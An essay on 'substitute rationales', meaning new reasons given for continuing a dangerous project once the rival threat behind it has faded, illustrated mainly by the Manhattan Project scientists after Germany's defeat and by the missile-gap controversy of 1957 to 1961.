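# New reasons for staying on a project after the rival threat that justified it has faded

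## What is a substitute rationale, and how does a rival-threat justification fail?

A substitute rationale is a new reason for continuing a project after the original reason has failed. The idea matters most for dangerous national projects, which people often join because a hostile rival might get there first. Physicists gave that reason for building the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could, American defence analysts gave it for building long-range missiles before the Soviet Union, and some AI researchers have given it for building advanced AI before China. If the rival turns out to be weak, or beaten, or never to have been racing at all, the people on the project have to decide whether to continue. Those who do may argue instead that the weapon will end the war sooner, that its owner will shape the peace, that careful people should be the ones to build it, or that somebody will build it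 anyway.

In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the edited transcript of a 1981 interview for the BBC television programme *Horizon*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an unusually frank account of missing that moment. He was working on his doctorate when he was invited to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. He did not want to interrupt his research, and the weapon scared him. But he knew of no reason why the Germans couldn't build such a bomb if the Americans could, so he felt he should help "in order to protect civilization". He reasoned from what physics allowed and mentions no evidence that a German bomb project existed.

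Feynman worked on the atomic bomb at Princeton and then at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, he kept working. Of the idea that he now had to reconsider why, he said "not the singlest thought came to my mind at all". He called this immoral because he had joined for a particular reason and failed to notice that the reason had gone. He did not say that he should have resigned. People who have decided on a project, he said, just keep trying to make it succeed.

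So Feynman, as he remembered it, had no substitute rationale in 1945, good or bad. Some of his colleagues did have reasons for staying, including the war with Japan. A thirty-six-year-old memory is weak evidence of what he was thinking in a particular month, though few people would invent one that makes them look this careless.

### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

These cases all start with a rival-threat rationale, the justification that "we must build this because a dangerous rival may build it first". Similarly, suppose a baker signs a lease on a second shop because she hears that a supermarket chain is about to open a bakery on the same street. The chain drops its plan, but she carries on fitting out the shop. When her husband asks why, she gives a substitute rationale, that people at that end of town have nowhere to buy decent bread.

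The neighbourhood may well have no decent bread. If so, that fact counts in favour of opening a shop there, whether or not the baker cares about it. Philosophers call such a consideration a normative reason. A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts. Often the same consideration is both, but it can be one without the other. The rumour about the chain led the baker to sign her lease, and would have done so even if it had been false. The shortage of bread might be an excellent reason to open the shop and still have nothing to do with why she carries on. She may be doing so because she has paid for the ovens, or because she has told everyone she knows.

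In that case her answer is a post-hoc rationalization, which means a justification that a person produces after making a choice, that did not produce the choice, and that would not change it if refuted. Suppose the baker learns that a market stall sells very good bread on that street six days a week. This is a possible defeater, a finding that would make a person give up a reason. If she now looks for a way out of the lease, the bread was part of what kept her going. If she carries on and discovers that she has always wanted a shop with a garden, it probably wasn't. (Telling the two apart in real cases, where nobody gets to run the experiment, takes more careful tests.)

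A reason can be good and still be a rationalization, because the term describes only how the reason relates to the choice. A baker may be right that her neighbourhood badly needs bread, even if she would have opened the shop regardless. A reason's lateness also doesn't by itself make it a rationalization. If a reason first occurred to her in June, it can't explain why she signed a lease in March, but it can explain her decision in June about whether to go on.

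### Five ways for the threat to stop justifying the work

A rival-threat rationale depends on several claims at once. Some rival is trying to build the thing. It is close enough to succeed. It will still be around, and hostile, when it does. It would not stop if others stopped. And building the thing first would actually help. Each claim can turn out false, which gives five ways of failing:

1. The rival never seriously tried.
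2. The rival tried, but fell too far behind to matter.
3. The rival has lost, through surrender or collapse.
4. The rival is willing to accept mutual limits.
5. Nobody can hold a useful lead over the rival, which will have the same thing soon afterwards.

The danger that justified the project is gone if the rival never tried, is hopelessly behind, has surrendered, or will agree to limits and keep them. But if nobody can hold a lead, the danger is as real as before, and racing offers no hope of averting it. People in that position need another remedy, such as an agreement or a defence.

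Evidence that the rival is strong and close behind rebuts the charge that it never tried or can't keep up, but not the charge that a lead won't last, which it makes more plausible if anything. Anyone defending a project therefore has to show that the rival is near enough to be dangerous but far enough behind for the lead to be worth having.

None of the five is as simple as it looks in a list. A rival that lags can catch up if the leader stops, so "too far behind" has to mean unable to finish before the danger has passed, even if the leader slows down. In a war, the danger can be dated to the end of the fighting. An open-ended competition in peacetime has no such date, so the claim is harder to establish. A rival's willingness to accept limits is a reason to negotiate, but it removes the danger only once both sides have agreed to terms that each can check.

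Defeat is the most final way for a rival threat to end, but it removes only the rival that lost. People can always name a new rival, which is a substitute rationale and needs evidence of its own. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* says that after Germany's surrender, only Japan remained as a possible atomic threat. It adds that a group of Japanese experts had concluded in early 1943 that a bomb might take their country ten years or more. The Manhattan Project's staff still had a war with Japan to end, but they were not in another race to build the bomb.

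How long a lead must last to be useful depends on what its holder plans to do with it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, which Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had helped bring about. Four years is a long time for finishing a war but a short one for permanently settling the postwar order. Someone who wants a bomb only to deter the rival from using its own needs no lead, so the objection that leads don't last doesn't weaken their argument.

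### The German case, 1939 to 1945

The fear of a German bomb was sensible at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army took over the country's uranium research when war broke out the following September. The Allies did not know how little that research achieved.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany missed its one slim chance of a bomb in mid-1940, when it had just beaten France and a new weapon seemed unnecessary. On their account, the official decisions came later, when they no longer affected the danger. In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for use in the war, and the army decided to hand the uranium work back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In its February 1942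 review of the project, the army put reactors first and found that it could not yet reliably assess the prospects for an explosive. By June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, had concluded that an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The V-2 cost about two billion marks, some 200 times the roughly ten million spent on the whole wartime nuclear programme.

That same June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's physics laboratory in Chicago, warned Washington that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed, like Feynman, that what one side could do, the other could too. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of the historian's 2024 book, describes autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as pivotal for both programmes in opposite ways: Germany lowered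 the priority of its work because a bomb looked too hard to make during the war, while the United States stepped up its own in case the war lasted long enough for a bomb to be decisive.

Historians still disagree about whether Germany belongs under "never seriously tried" or "fell too far behind". Walker says it depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, but the scientists, on his account, worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reject that claim about the scientists, and argue that Germany had no bomb programme that could fail, because nobody ever started one. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a short memorandum on how a uranium bomb would work, apparently in a few days. Popp and colleagues' best evidence is that no one in Germany produced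 an equivalent, although plenty of people there had the ability. Without one, officials had no basis for deciding to spend large sums.

In the older account, Germany tried to build a bomb and made mistakes. The Department of Energy, for example, says that the physicist Walther Bothe made a critical error in January 1941 that led Germany to rule out graphite for its reactors. Popp and colleagues cite recent work which found that Bothe's measurement was correct for the impure graphite Germany had, so ruling it out may have been reasonable for a project that was never going to produce a bomb. Their reading seems stronger on bomb design, though Reed co-wrote both the paper and the critical review of Walker, so the two are not independent. All sides agree that Germany had no large-scale programme. Popp and colleagues also think Germany might have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a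 determined effort by about mid-1940. They rate the chance as low, but it means that a physicist who feared a German bomb in 1940 was not being foolish.

The Allies learned only gradually that the German bomb programme was not a serious rival, and some learned earlier than others. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and was reassured, since the people a bomb project would have needed were publishing on other things. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, would not treat a lack of evidence for a German bomb as proof that there was none. His position was defensible for a general, but also convenient, because almost no finding short of total victory could have overturned it. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of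 Los Alamos, considered a German paper that suggested its writers were far behind, and warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies through Europe in search of German atomic work. In late November 1944, at the University of Strasbourg, it found papers showing that the German programme had not got past research and development. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, wrote years later, in a passage reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that this was "irrefutable documentary evidence", obtained eight months before the first American test. At the time, it seemed less conclusive. In December the German offensive in the Ardennes surprised Allied intelligence and cast doubt on the mission's conclusions, and rumours of a German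 bomb were still circulating in March 1945. According to the Department of Energy, the last fears ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured the bulk of Germany's uranium. When Germany surrendered in May, its physicists were still trying to get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942.

A fair-minded official with access to the intelligence had grounds to doubt the German bomb threat by the end of 1943, strong evidence against it from November 1944, and no excuse for believing in it after April 1945. Feynman's date is simpler because Germany's surrender was public knowledge. The first test came ten weeks after the surrender, on 16 July, and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

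Popp and colleagues offer two explanations for why the work continued. By 1944 the project had grown so costly and complex that stopping was out of the question, and after the German surrender the war in the Pacific was still raging. The first describes momentum, which might explain why people kept going without giving them a good reason to. The second could be a good reason, because people were dying in the Pacific and a weapon that shortened the war might save some of them. It came late as a reason for building the bomb, but it may have been a good one all the same. Or it may have been something people said while momentum kept them going, in which case refuting it would not have stopped the work. We can ask anyone who gives a new reason for staying on a project whether the reason is good, and whether they would leave if it weren't.

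## What reasons did Manhattan Project scientists give for staying, and did their conduct fit them?

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, did stop. He came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944 and went home that December because he had learned that Germany was not building a bomb. He had started work on the idea in 1939, after the German army overran Poland, reasoning that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of another could keep him from using it. He first told this story publicly in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). In the long extract that a museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*, he asked why others who had joined because of Germany had not also stopped.

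After Rotblat announced that he was leaving, security officers forbade him to discuss it, so his account of why others stayed comes from earlier conversations at Los Alamos and from much later ones. The most common reason, he said, was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and they put off any argument about the bomb's use until after the test. Others put it off until after the war. They thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the fighting with Japan, and they meant to help prevent its use again in peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat did, but would not take a stand alone because they feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others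 decide what to do with it.

Curiosity explains why a scientist would want to see the test in New Mexico, but it isn't a reason for anybody to have the bomb. The scientists who gave this reason planned to wait for the test result before joining the debate about the bomb, and that plan could hardly work. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and on the same day a cruiser left San Francisco carrying parts of the Hiroshima bomb, a simpler design that its makers did not think they needed to test. Anyone who had waited for the result had three weeks to debate before that bomb was dropped.

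The scientists who worried about their careers at least admitted that the justification had gone. Many of them were young, with families, in a closed military town. They stayed for a private reason and said so. The majority left the question to others and gave no reason for the project. Feynman, who kept working and forgot to ask himself why, was in a similar position.

The remaining reason on Rotblat's list, the war with Japan, is the only one that gave the project itself a new rationale. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that news of Japanese cruelty to prisoners of war had changed many people's minds. They had wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, but now they thought they might have to use it. A bomb built to deter Hitler could serve its purpose without being used. Shortening the Pacific war meant using the bomb, or at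 least threatening to, against a country that had none, so people who had accepted the bomb as a deterrent had not thereby accepted this new purpose.

### What Groves said at dinner

According to Rotblat, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. The dinner was at the house of James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, where Rotblat was lodging. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt that Groves's remark was a betrayal of an ally.

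Rotblat said he was giving Groves's meaning and not his exact words, and the wording varies between accounts. In Rotblat's 1985 account, Groves called subduing the Russians "the real purpose" of the project. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes a version with "the whole purpose". In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, now in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat said Groves had described it as only one of the project's purposes. The difference matters because generals normally expect a new weapon to be useful against the next enemy, but if that was the whole purpose from the start, Groves had physicists working under false pretences.

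The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves*, thought it plausible that the dinner happened as Rotblat told it, as did Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, though he found the story a little "too perfect". Other evidence shows that people above Groves were thinking along similar lines by the spring of 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, to discuss international control of atomic energy. Szilard later recalled, in words that Byers (2002) quotes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, that Byrnes thought American possession of the bomb "would render the Russians more manageable". Officials who took this view still had a reason to build the bomb after the German threat collapsed.

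### Robert Wilson's meeting

Rotblat had worked at Los Alamos in Robert Wilson's cyclotron group (Brown, 2025, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*). A few weeks or months after Rotblat left, Wilson called a meeting to ask why they were all still building the bomb. He did not know that Rotblat had left over that question. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

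In his 1970 essay *The Conscience of a Physicist*, Wilson recalled that as a graduate student he had believed in pacifism, however just the cause against Hitler might seem. At Los Alamos, when he was about thirty, he tried to talk to Oppenheimer about the politics of the bomb, including why the Russians had no part in it, but Oppenheimer always changed the subject. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had escaped from occupied Copenhagen in 1943 and whom Wilson called almost the conscience of the project, was more willing to talk.

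In April 1982, Wilson described the meeting to the historian Owen Gingerich, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*. He had put up notices for a discussion of the "Impact of the Gadget" (the gadget was the bomb), a title that made fun of the solemn "impact" talks his group had known at Princeton. Oppenheimer called him in and warned that Army intelligence would make trouble. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited him. Oppenheimer came, as did perhaps twenty other people, including the theorist Victor Weisskopf. Wilson put the date somewhere between January and April 1945, when Germany had not surrendered but they were all fairly sure that it would.

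Wilson recalled that Oppenheimer dominated the meeting. Delegates from the Allied countries would gather in San Francisco on 25 April to set up the United Nations. Oppenheimer argued that if they did so without knowing that an atomic bomb was possible, they would be organizing peace for a world that was about to disappear, because if the Americans could make a bomb, sooner or later anybody could. The physicists also distrusted the security people, and suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had already set one off dramatically. Wilson recalled them agreeing that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, "if for no other reason than that a true peace could ...".

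This was a respectable substitute rationale. It rested on a benefit that only a finished bomb would bring about and a reason why silence would be dangerous, and it included a date, so anyone could later check it against events. It also suited people who had come to Los Alamos with bad consciences, because it let them see the same work as a contribution to peace.

In an unscripted 1982 interview, Wilson began his account of the conclusion with "We came to the rationalization", then broke off to say that they had discussed many possibilities. He may have meant only that they reasoned their way there, so the word alone is weak evidence. But Lamperti quotes him saying that in terms of everything he believed in he would have liked to stop, and that he couldn't understand why he hadn't. In 1970, for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first test, Wilson wrote that Germany's defeat had not made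 him re-examine his work. "The thought never occurred" to him, and as far as he knew none of his friends raised the question at the time either.

That looks like a flat contradiction of the 1982 interview, in which he remembered calling a meeting about exactly this. Both recollections can be right if the meeting came first. The group would then have settled in the winter what it would do when Germany lost, and when Germany did lose, in May, nobody reopened the matter. If that is what happened, the argument about San Francisco had done something that an argument ought not to do. It had closed the question so firmly that people didn't notice when its own conditions failed. (The other possibility is that a lively evening grew in Wilson's memory into a debate with a conclusion. Lamperti, drawing on Kai Bird and Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, describes several such discussions and agrees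 about Oppenheimer's part in them, which makes pure invention unlikely.)

### The San Francisco deadline

An argument for staying that depends on a date can be tested by asking whether people changed what they were doing to suit it. If the bomb had to be public knowledge before the United Nations took shape, somebody needed to get it ready by the spring, have the delegates told another way, or ask for a delay.

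The bomb was never going to be ready by the spring. At the end of December 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff to expect the first one around 1 August 1945. Oppenheimer, whose laboratory was building it, presumably knew roughly what Groves knew. The San Francisco conference opened on schedule on 25 April, and the delegates signed the Charter on 26 June. The first test took place in secret twenty days later, and the world learned of the bomb from the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August, six weeks after the stated deadline had passed. Wilson later said that "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day", and Byers describes a race against the clock at Los Alamos to assemble the bombs.

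A member of Wilson's group could answer that the members of the United Nations needed to know about the bomb while they could still do something about it, and that this did not depend on meeting the deadline of the San Francisco conference. The conference produced only a charter, and the organization's working life still lay ahead. Events support this answer up to a point. The Charter took effect in October 1945, the General Assembly first met in January 1946, and its first resolution set up a commission to deal with atomic energy, which it would not have done if its members had not known about the bomb.

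The reply is a good one, but it supports a weaker argument than the one Oppenheimer made. The Charter fixed the powers of the Security Council, including the veto, and the delegates agreed to them without knowing what weapons the Council might have to deal with. More importantly, if the world only had to find out about the bomb early in the life of the United Nations, that gave nobody a reason to work flat out through June and July. A slower programme, or a test with foreign observers in the autumn, would have met that need just as well.

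The world could also have learned about the bomb before anyone had built one, which was closer to what Bohr wanted. *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) prints a 1964 talk at Los Alamos in which Oppenheimer explained Bohr's thinking. Bohr expected the wartime alliance to break down and an arms race to follow. He thought that the Western governments should consult the Soviet Union very early, as an ally, and that no control of atomic energy could work without a very open world. He was also interested in the weapon's power, and his first serious question on reaching Los Alamos was whether it was really big enough. But his plan depended on talking to the Russians while the bomb was still a project. At the meeting, Oppenheimer took Bohr's worry about the postwar world and made it a reason to finish the bomb.

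Wilson's group had some excuse for not following Bohr's plan. Bohr had already put it to Roosevelt, who listened sympathetically, and to Churchill, who rejected it angrily. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a note ruling it out. So the physicists were right to suspect that their governments would keep the secret for as long as they could. But this also undermines the group's own plan, because governments that had just refused to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb were unlikely to arrange a demonstration for the United Nations, and the people at the meeting had no power to arrange one themselves.

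Officials also saw the connection between the bomb and the peace. On 25 April, the day the conference opened, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, gave President Truman a memorandum that survives in *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman* (1945). He wrote that it would be unrealistic to approach any world peace organization without an appreciation of the new weapon. Oppenheimer had told Wilson's meeting something similar. A large difference is that Stimson wanted "the leaders of our country" to understand the weapon, and he could see to that by talking to them.

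The postwar reason had more influence on conduct in Chicago. The Manhattan Project's laboratory there had solved most of its big problems, so its scientists had time to think, and they held seminars on the future despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. On 11 June a committee under the physicist James Franck sent Stimson a report arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would lose America public support around the world, start an arms race and damage the chances of international control. The committee wanted the United States to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited area. Its main concern was the postwar order, and this led it to a recommendation that made its employers' plans harder to carry out.

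The conclusion of Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos, to build the bomb "and demonstrate it", could be read in two ways. Wilson wanted a demonstration without victims, and Lamperti reports that he often argued with Oppenheimer about it. Oppenheimer held that the world needed to see how terrible the weapon was, and an attack on a city would serve that purpose too. On 16 June, with the San Francisco conference still in session, he and three other physicists on a panel advising the government answered the Franck committee, writing, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The same document also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate, which suggests that Oppenheimer meant what he had said about the peace. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual force.

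Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory and sat on the panel with Oppenheimer, thought American dominance could keep the peace. He wrote in 1946 that an air force with atomic bombs, "well dispersed over the earth", could police the world and prevent war, and that America had to hurry because its monopoly would not last. Wilson, by contrast, wanted the bomb out in the open so that no country could dominate by keeping it. Both gave the future of the world as their reason for wanting the bomb finished in 1945. Since they reached the same conclusion from opposite hopes, it is fair to suspect that they wanted to finish the bomb before they had these reasons for it.

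### Ending the war with Japan

The war with Japan was a new reason for the scientists but not for the officials above them. Byers found that officials had talked of Japan as the target long before Germany was out of the race. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships. It reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from it. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might "perhaps, after mature consideration", use the bomb against the Japanese. Byers and the historians she cites found no sign that anyone systematically considered using it in Europe. Lamperti recounts that after Strasbourg, Goudsmit, of the Alsos mission, told one of Groves's officers, a major, that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans wouldn't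 have to use theirs. The major replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

On 27 March 1945, as the original reason for the project was lapsing, the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. By Groves's account, he replied that he had heard of nobody, and that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but that it would still be necessary to go ahead. In the passage that Byers quotes, Groves mentions the reputations but does not explain why going ahead would still be necessary.

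Ending the war was still a legitimate reason to stay. By the summer of 1945 the fighting had killed enormous numbers of people, and American commanders planned to invade Japan on 1 November. A physicist with a brother in the Marines could keep working for that reason alone, without a theory of postwar order. But it justified finishing and dropping the bomb only if the bomb was better than the other ways of ending the war, and somebody had to compare them.

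The Franck committee proposed the alternative of demonstrating the bomb to protect the chance of an arms agreement, but a demonstration might also have induced Japan to surrender. Compton forwarded the report on 12 June with a covering memo that Byers reads as an attempt to blunt its effect, and the advisory panel rejected the idea four days later. The panel had respectable grounds. The bomb might fail during the demonstration, only one or two would be ready that summer, and Japan's military leaders might be unmoved. But the panel was in no position to judge whether the bomb was needed at all. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that its members had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan and had believed an invasion was inevitable because people had told them so.

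The United States could also have changed the surrender terms. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, and Japan's leaders badly wanted to keep their emperor. Szilard was too confident when he said in 1960 that violence would have been unnecessary if America had been willing to negotiate, since Japan was already suing for peace. The Japanese government was divided, and its approaches through Moscow offered no agreed terms. Still, the US government could have said that the emperor might stay, as he eventually did, but it chose not to say so before the bombs fell.

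The Soviet Union had promised at Yalta in February to enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered. It declared war on 8 August, exactly three months after VE Day and two days after Hiroshima. American leaders knew roughly when this would happen and could have waited to see how Tokyo responded. They could also have relied on blockade and conventional bombing. In June some American commanders thought these could force a surrender without an invasion, as did members of the US Strategic Bombing Survey who had returned from Germany for consultation. In 1946 the Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion.

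Byers rightly argues that the twelve weeks between Hiroshima and the planned invasion left time to try a demonstration first. But more people would have died during the delay. The blockade was starving people, ordinary firebombs had killed perhaps 100,000 in Tokyo in one night in March, and the war was still killing civilians across occupied Asia. These deaths count against waiting, and they are the strongest consideration on the side of those who wanted to end the war quickly by any available means.

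Stimson made the official case for using the bomb in a February 1947 *Harper's Magazine* article, "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb". He wrote that he had expected an invasion to cause over a million casualties among American forces alone. He thought that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his military advisers surrender, and that a demonstration was impractical. By his account, the government had considered the alternatives and found the bomb the "least abhorrent choice".

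Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, spent years challenging this account. In a 1986 essay he pointed out that military planners in June 1945 had estimated American deaths in an invasion at 46,000 or fewer, and he argued that the much larger numbers were a postwar myth. (The military historian D. M. Giangreco has since defended higher figures using other wartime files.) Bernstein also showed that James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the bomb's administrators, pressed Stimson to write the article because he was worried by public criticism. Bernstein's most serious charge against the comparison was that leaders in 1945 did not look for ways to avoid using the bomb, because they had assumed since Roosevelt's time that they would use it and saw no reason not to.

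Bernstein's work only partly supports the view that the bomb was obviously unnecessary. He thought a combination of alternatives would probably have ended the war before November, but that no single one was certain to, and he criticized the Strategic Bombing Survey for claiming more than its own interviews with Japanese leaders supported. Stimson conceded in his 1948 memoirs that America might have prolonged the war by its delay in making its position on the emperor clear. Together, these accounts weaken the argument that the bomb would save lives but don't refute it. Even 46,000 American deaths would be a great deal to prevent, and the bombs may well have prevented more than that if deaths on all sides are counted. The official case looks weak in its claim that anyone had carefully weighed the choices. The scientists at Los Alamos trusted their superiors to consider whether the bomb was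 the best way to end the war, but their superiors were mostly concerned with how soon they could drop it.

Some of the scientists' later conduct counts in their favour. Of those who told Rotblat that they would work against the bomb once peace returned, a good many kept their word. Within months of Hiroshima, project scientists had formed groups that merged into what is now the Federation of American Scientists, and they campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Wilson returned to pacifism and refused to have anything to do with secret projects. If momentum alone had kept these people at work in 1945, it is hard to see why they would have changed course as soon as Japan surrendered. Oppenheimer's case is less clear. In *Oppenheimer’s Farewell Speech*, Oppenheimer (1945) defended the bomb to his old staff that November as inevitable, which is yet another argument. By 1965, as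 CBS News reports in *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, he said he was not "confident that a better course was then open" for ending the war, and also that the scientists' consciences should not be entirely easy.

### How far to trust the testimony

Most of what we know about the scientists' reasons comes from recollections in old age. Wilson described his meeting thirty-seven years later, and Rotblat listed his colleagues' reasons after forty, when both knew how events had turned out. Rotblat was also describing other people's motives, and he had reason to judge them harshly. The papers from 1945 come mainly from officials and the Chicago group. They are good evidence of what Groves, Stimson and Franck thought, but offer little evidence of what ordinary physicists in New Mexico thought.

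Rotblat misremembered some small details. He recalled arriving at Los Alamos in January 1944, but OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a government history, dates his arrival in New York to mid-February. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, found him in Groves's appointment book for 25 February. Rotblat may have been right about a more important date. He told Sherwin in 1989 that Chadwick had brought him the news about Germany in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because the Alsos mission did not find its evidence at Strasbourg until late November. But British intelligence had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier, and Chadwick was well placed to hear of it.

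Rotblat's reasons for leaving deserve the same scrutiny as everyone else's reasons for staying. Near the start of his 1985 article, he wrote that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", though "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". He had refused British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland after the war, and Groves had let him join the project as an exception. His wife, Tola, had been too ill to travel with him in August 1939, and the last letter he received from her was from that December. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he heard nothing more of his family until the spring of 1945, when he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola at Belzec. The security officers would not let him say why he was leaving, and Chadwick suggested that he give worry about his wife as the reason, which Rotblat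 admitted to Sherwin was partly true.

At a 2012 event that Wellerstein attended, Brown argued that Chadwick had partly pushed Rotblat out. Several French scientists on the project wanted to visit their former chief in Paris, who was a Communist. Groves objected, and the British and Americans quarrelled over it. This gave Chadwick a reason to remove anyone who wasn't British from his delegation. He also wanted Rotblat in Liverpool, where he saw "very obvious advantages" in having a man with more cyclotron experience than anyone else in England. In 2025, Brown wrote that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" that Rotblat gave, "but no less noble".

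People sometimes count the physicist Jeremy Bernstein among the doubters, but his November 2005 article in The New York Review of Books does not dispute Rotblat's motives. Bernstein had asked Rotblat about them by email in the last years of Rotblat's life. Rotblat replied that Groves's remark at the dinner had shocked him, but that the news about Germany had made him leave. He stayed for about eight months after the dinner, which led Norris to conclude that the German news was the more likely reason. Rotblat's reply also fits his admission that he had doubted the German threat from the moment he saw how huge the American effort was, but had kept working for most of a year in case the Germans found a short cut. He left soon after that possibility had been ruled out.

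The German news was probably what moved Rotblat to leave, but someone in a different position might have heard it and stayed. Rotblat had somewhere to go and a chief who wanted him there, and he answered to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer. An American physicist who walked out in 1944 had none of that and might have faced the draft. Leaving was also made unpleasant on purpose. When Rotblat applied to go, he discovered that the security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could prove that much of it was false, but they still would not let him tell anyone why he was leaving. Nobody compiled a file on the people who stayed or asked them to justify themselves. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit the news about Germany to keep the scientists working, so many of them never learned the fact that probably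 decided Rotblat.

Rotblat's later conduct is better evidence of his motives than anything he wrote in 1985, but it is mixed. He took no further part in building weapons, and he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament. But he did not leave nuclear physics until about 1950, when he moved to a London hospital college to work on its medical uses. According to Brown, he went on teaching the subject until then to people he knew would join Britain's own atomic programme. He also did not rule out working on a bomb again. If a similar threat arose, he wrote, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

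## What happened in other weapons programmes when the rival proved weaker than feared?

In 1957, American analysts again believed that the United States was losing an arms race to a dictatorship. Unlike Germany, which never built an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union did develop the weapon they feared, the intercontinental ballistic missile. It did so before the United States, but built very few.

### The missile gap

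In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Within weeks, Soviet rockets launched the first two satellites. In its later history, the CIA (1975) traced the "missile gap" controversy to an estimate its analysts helped draft that autumn. According to the estimate, the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy the US bomber force on the ground.

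Analysts had little evidence, and their forecasts varied with the agency they worked for. Late in 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and Air Force intelligence projected 500. The Soviet Union had two in place at the end of 1960. A CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), compares forecasts for mid-1961 made a year earlier: 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in reply. These were mainly guesses at how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but readers took them as predictions of how many they would produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this reading by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy used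 the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for president, as speakers recalled at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap. The State Department's *September 1961*, a list of official papers, dates the revised intelligence estimate to 21 September. The American Prospect (1994) gives its finding as four Soviet ICBMs, all on low alert. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare gives 10 to 25 and calls even that an exaggeration, so four may be the number that analysts could find in the photographs. Either figure meant that the Soviet Union was not ahead, because the United States already had about 40 ICBMs and another 80 missiles in submarines.

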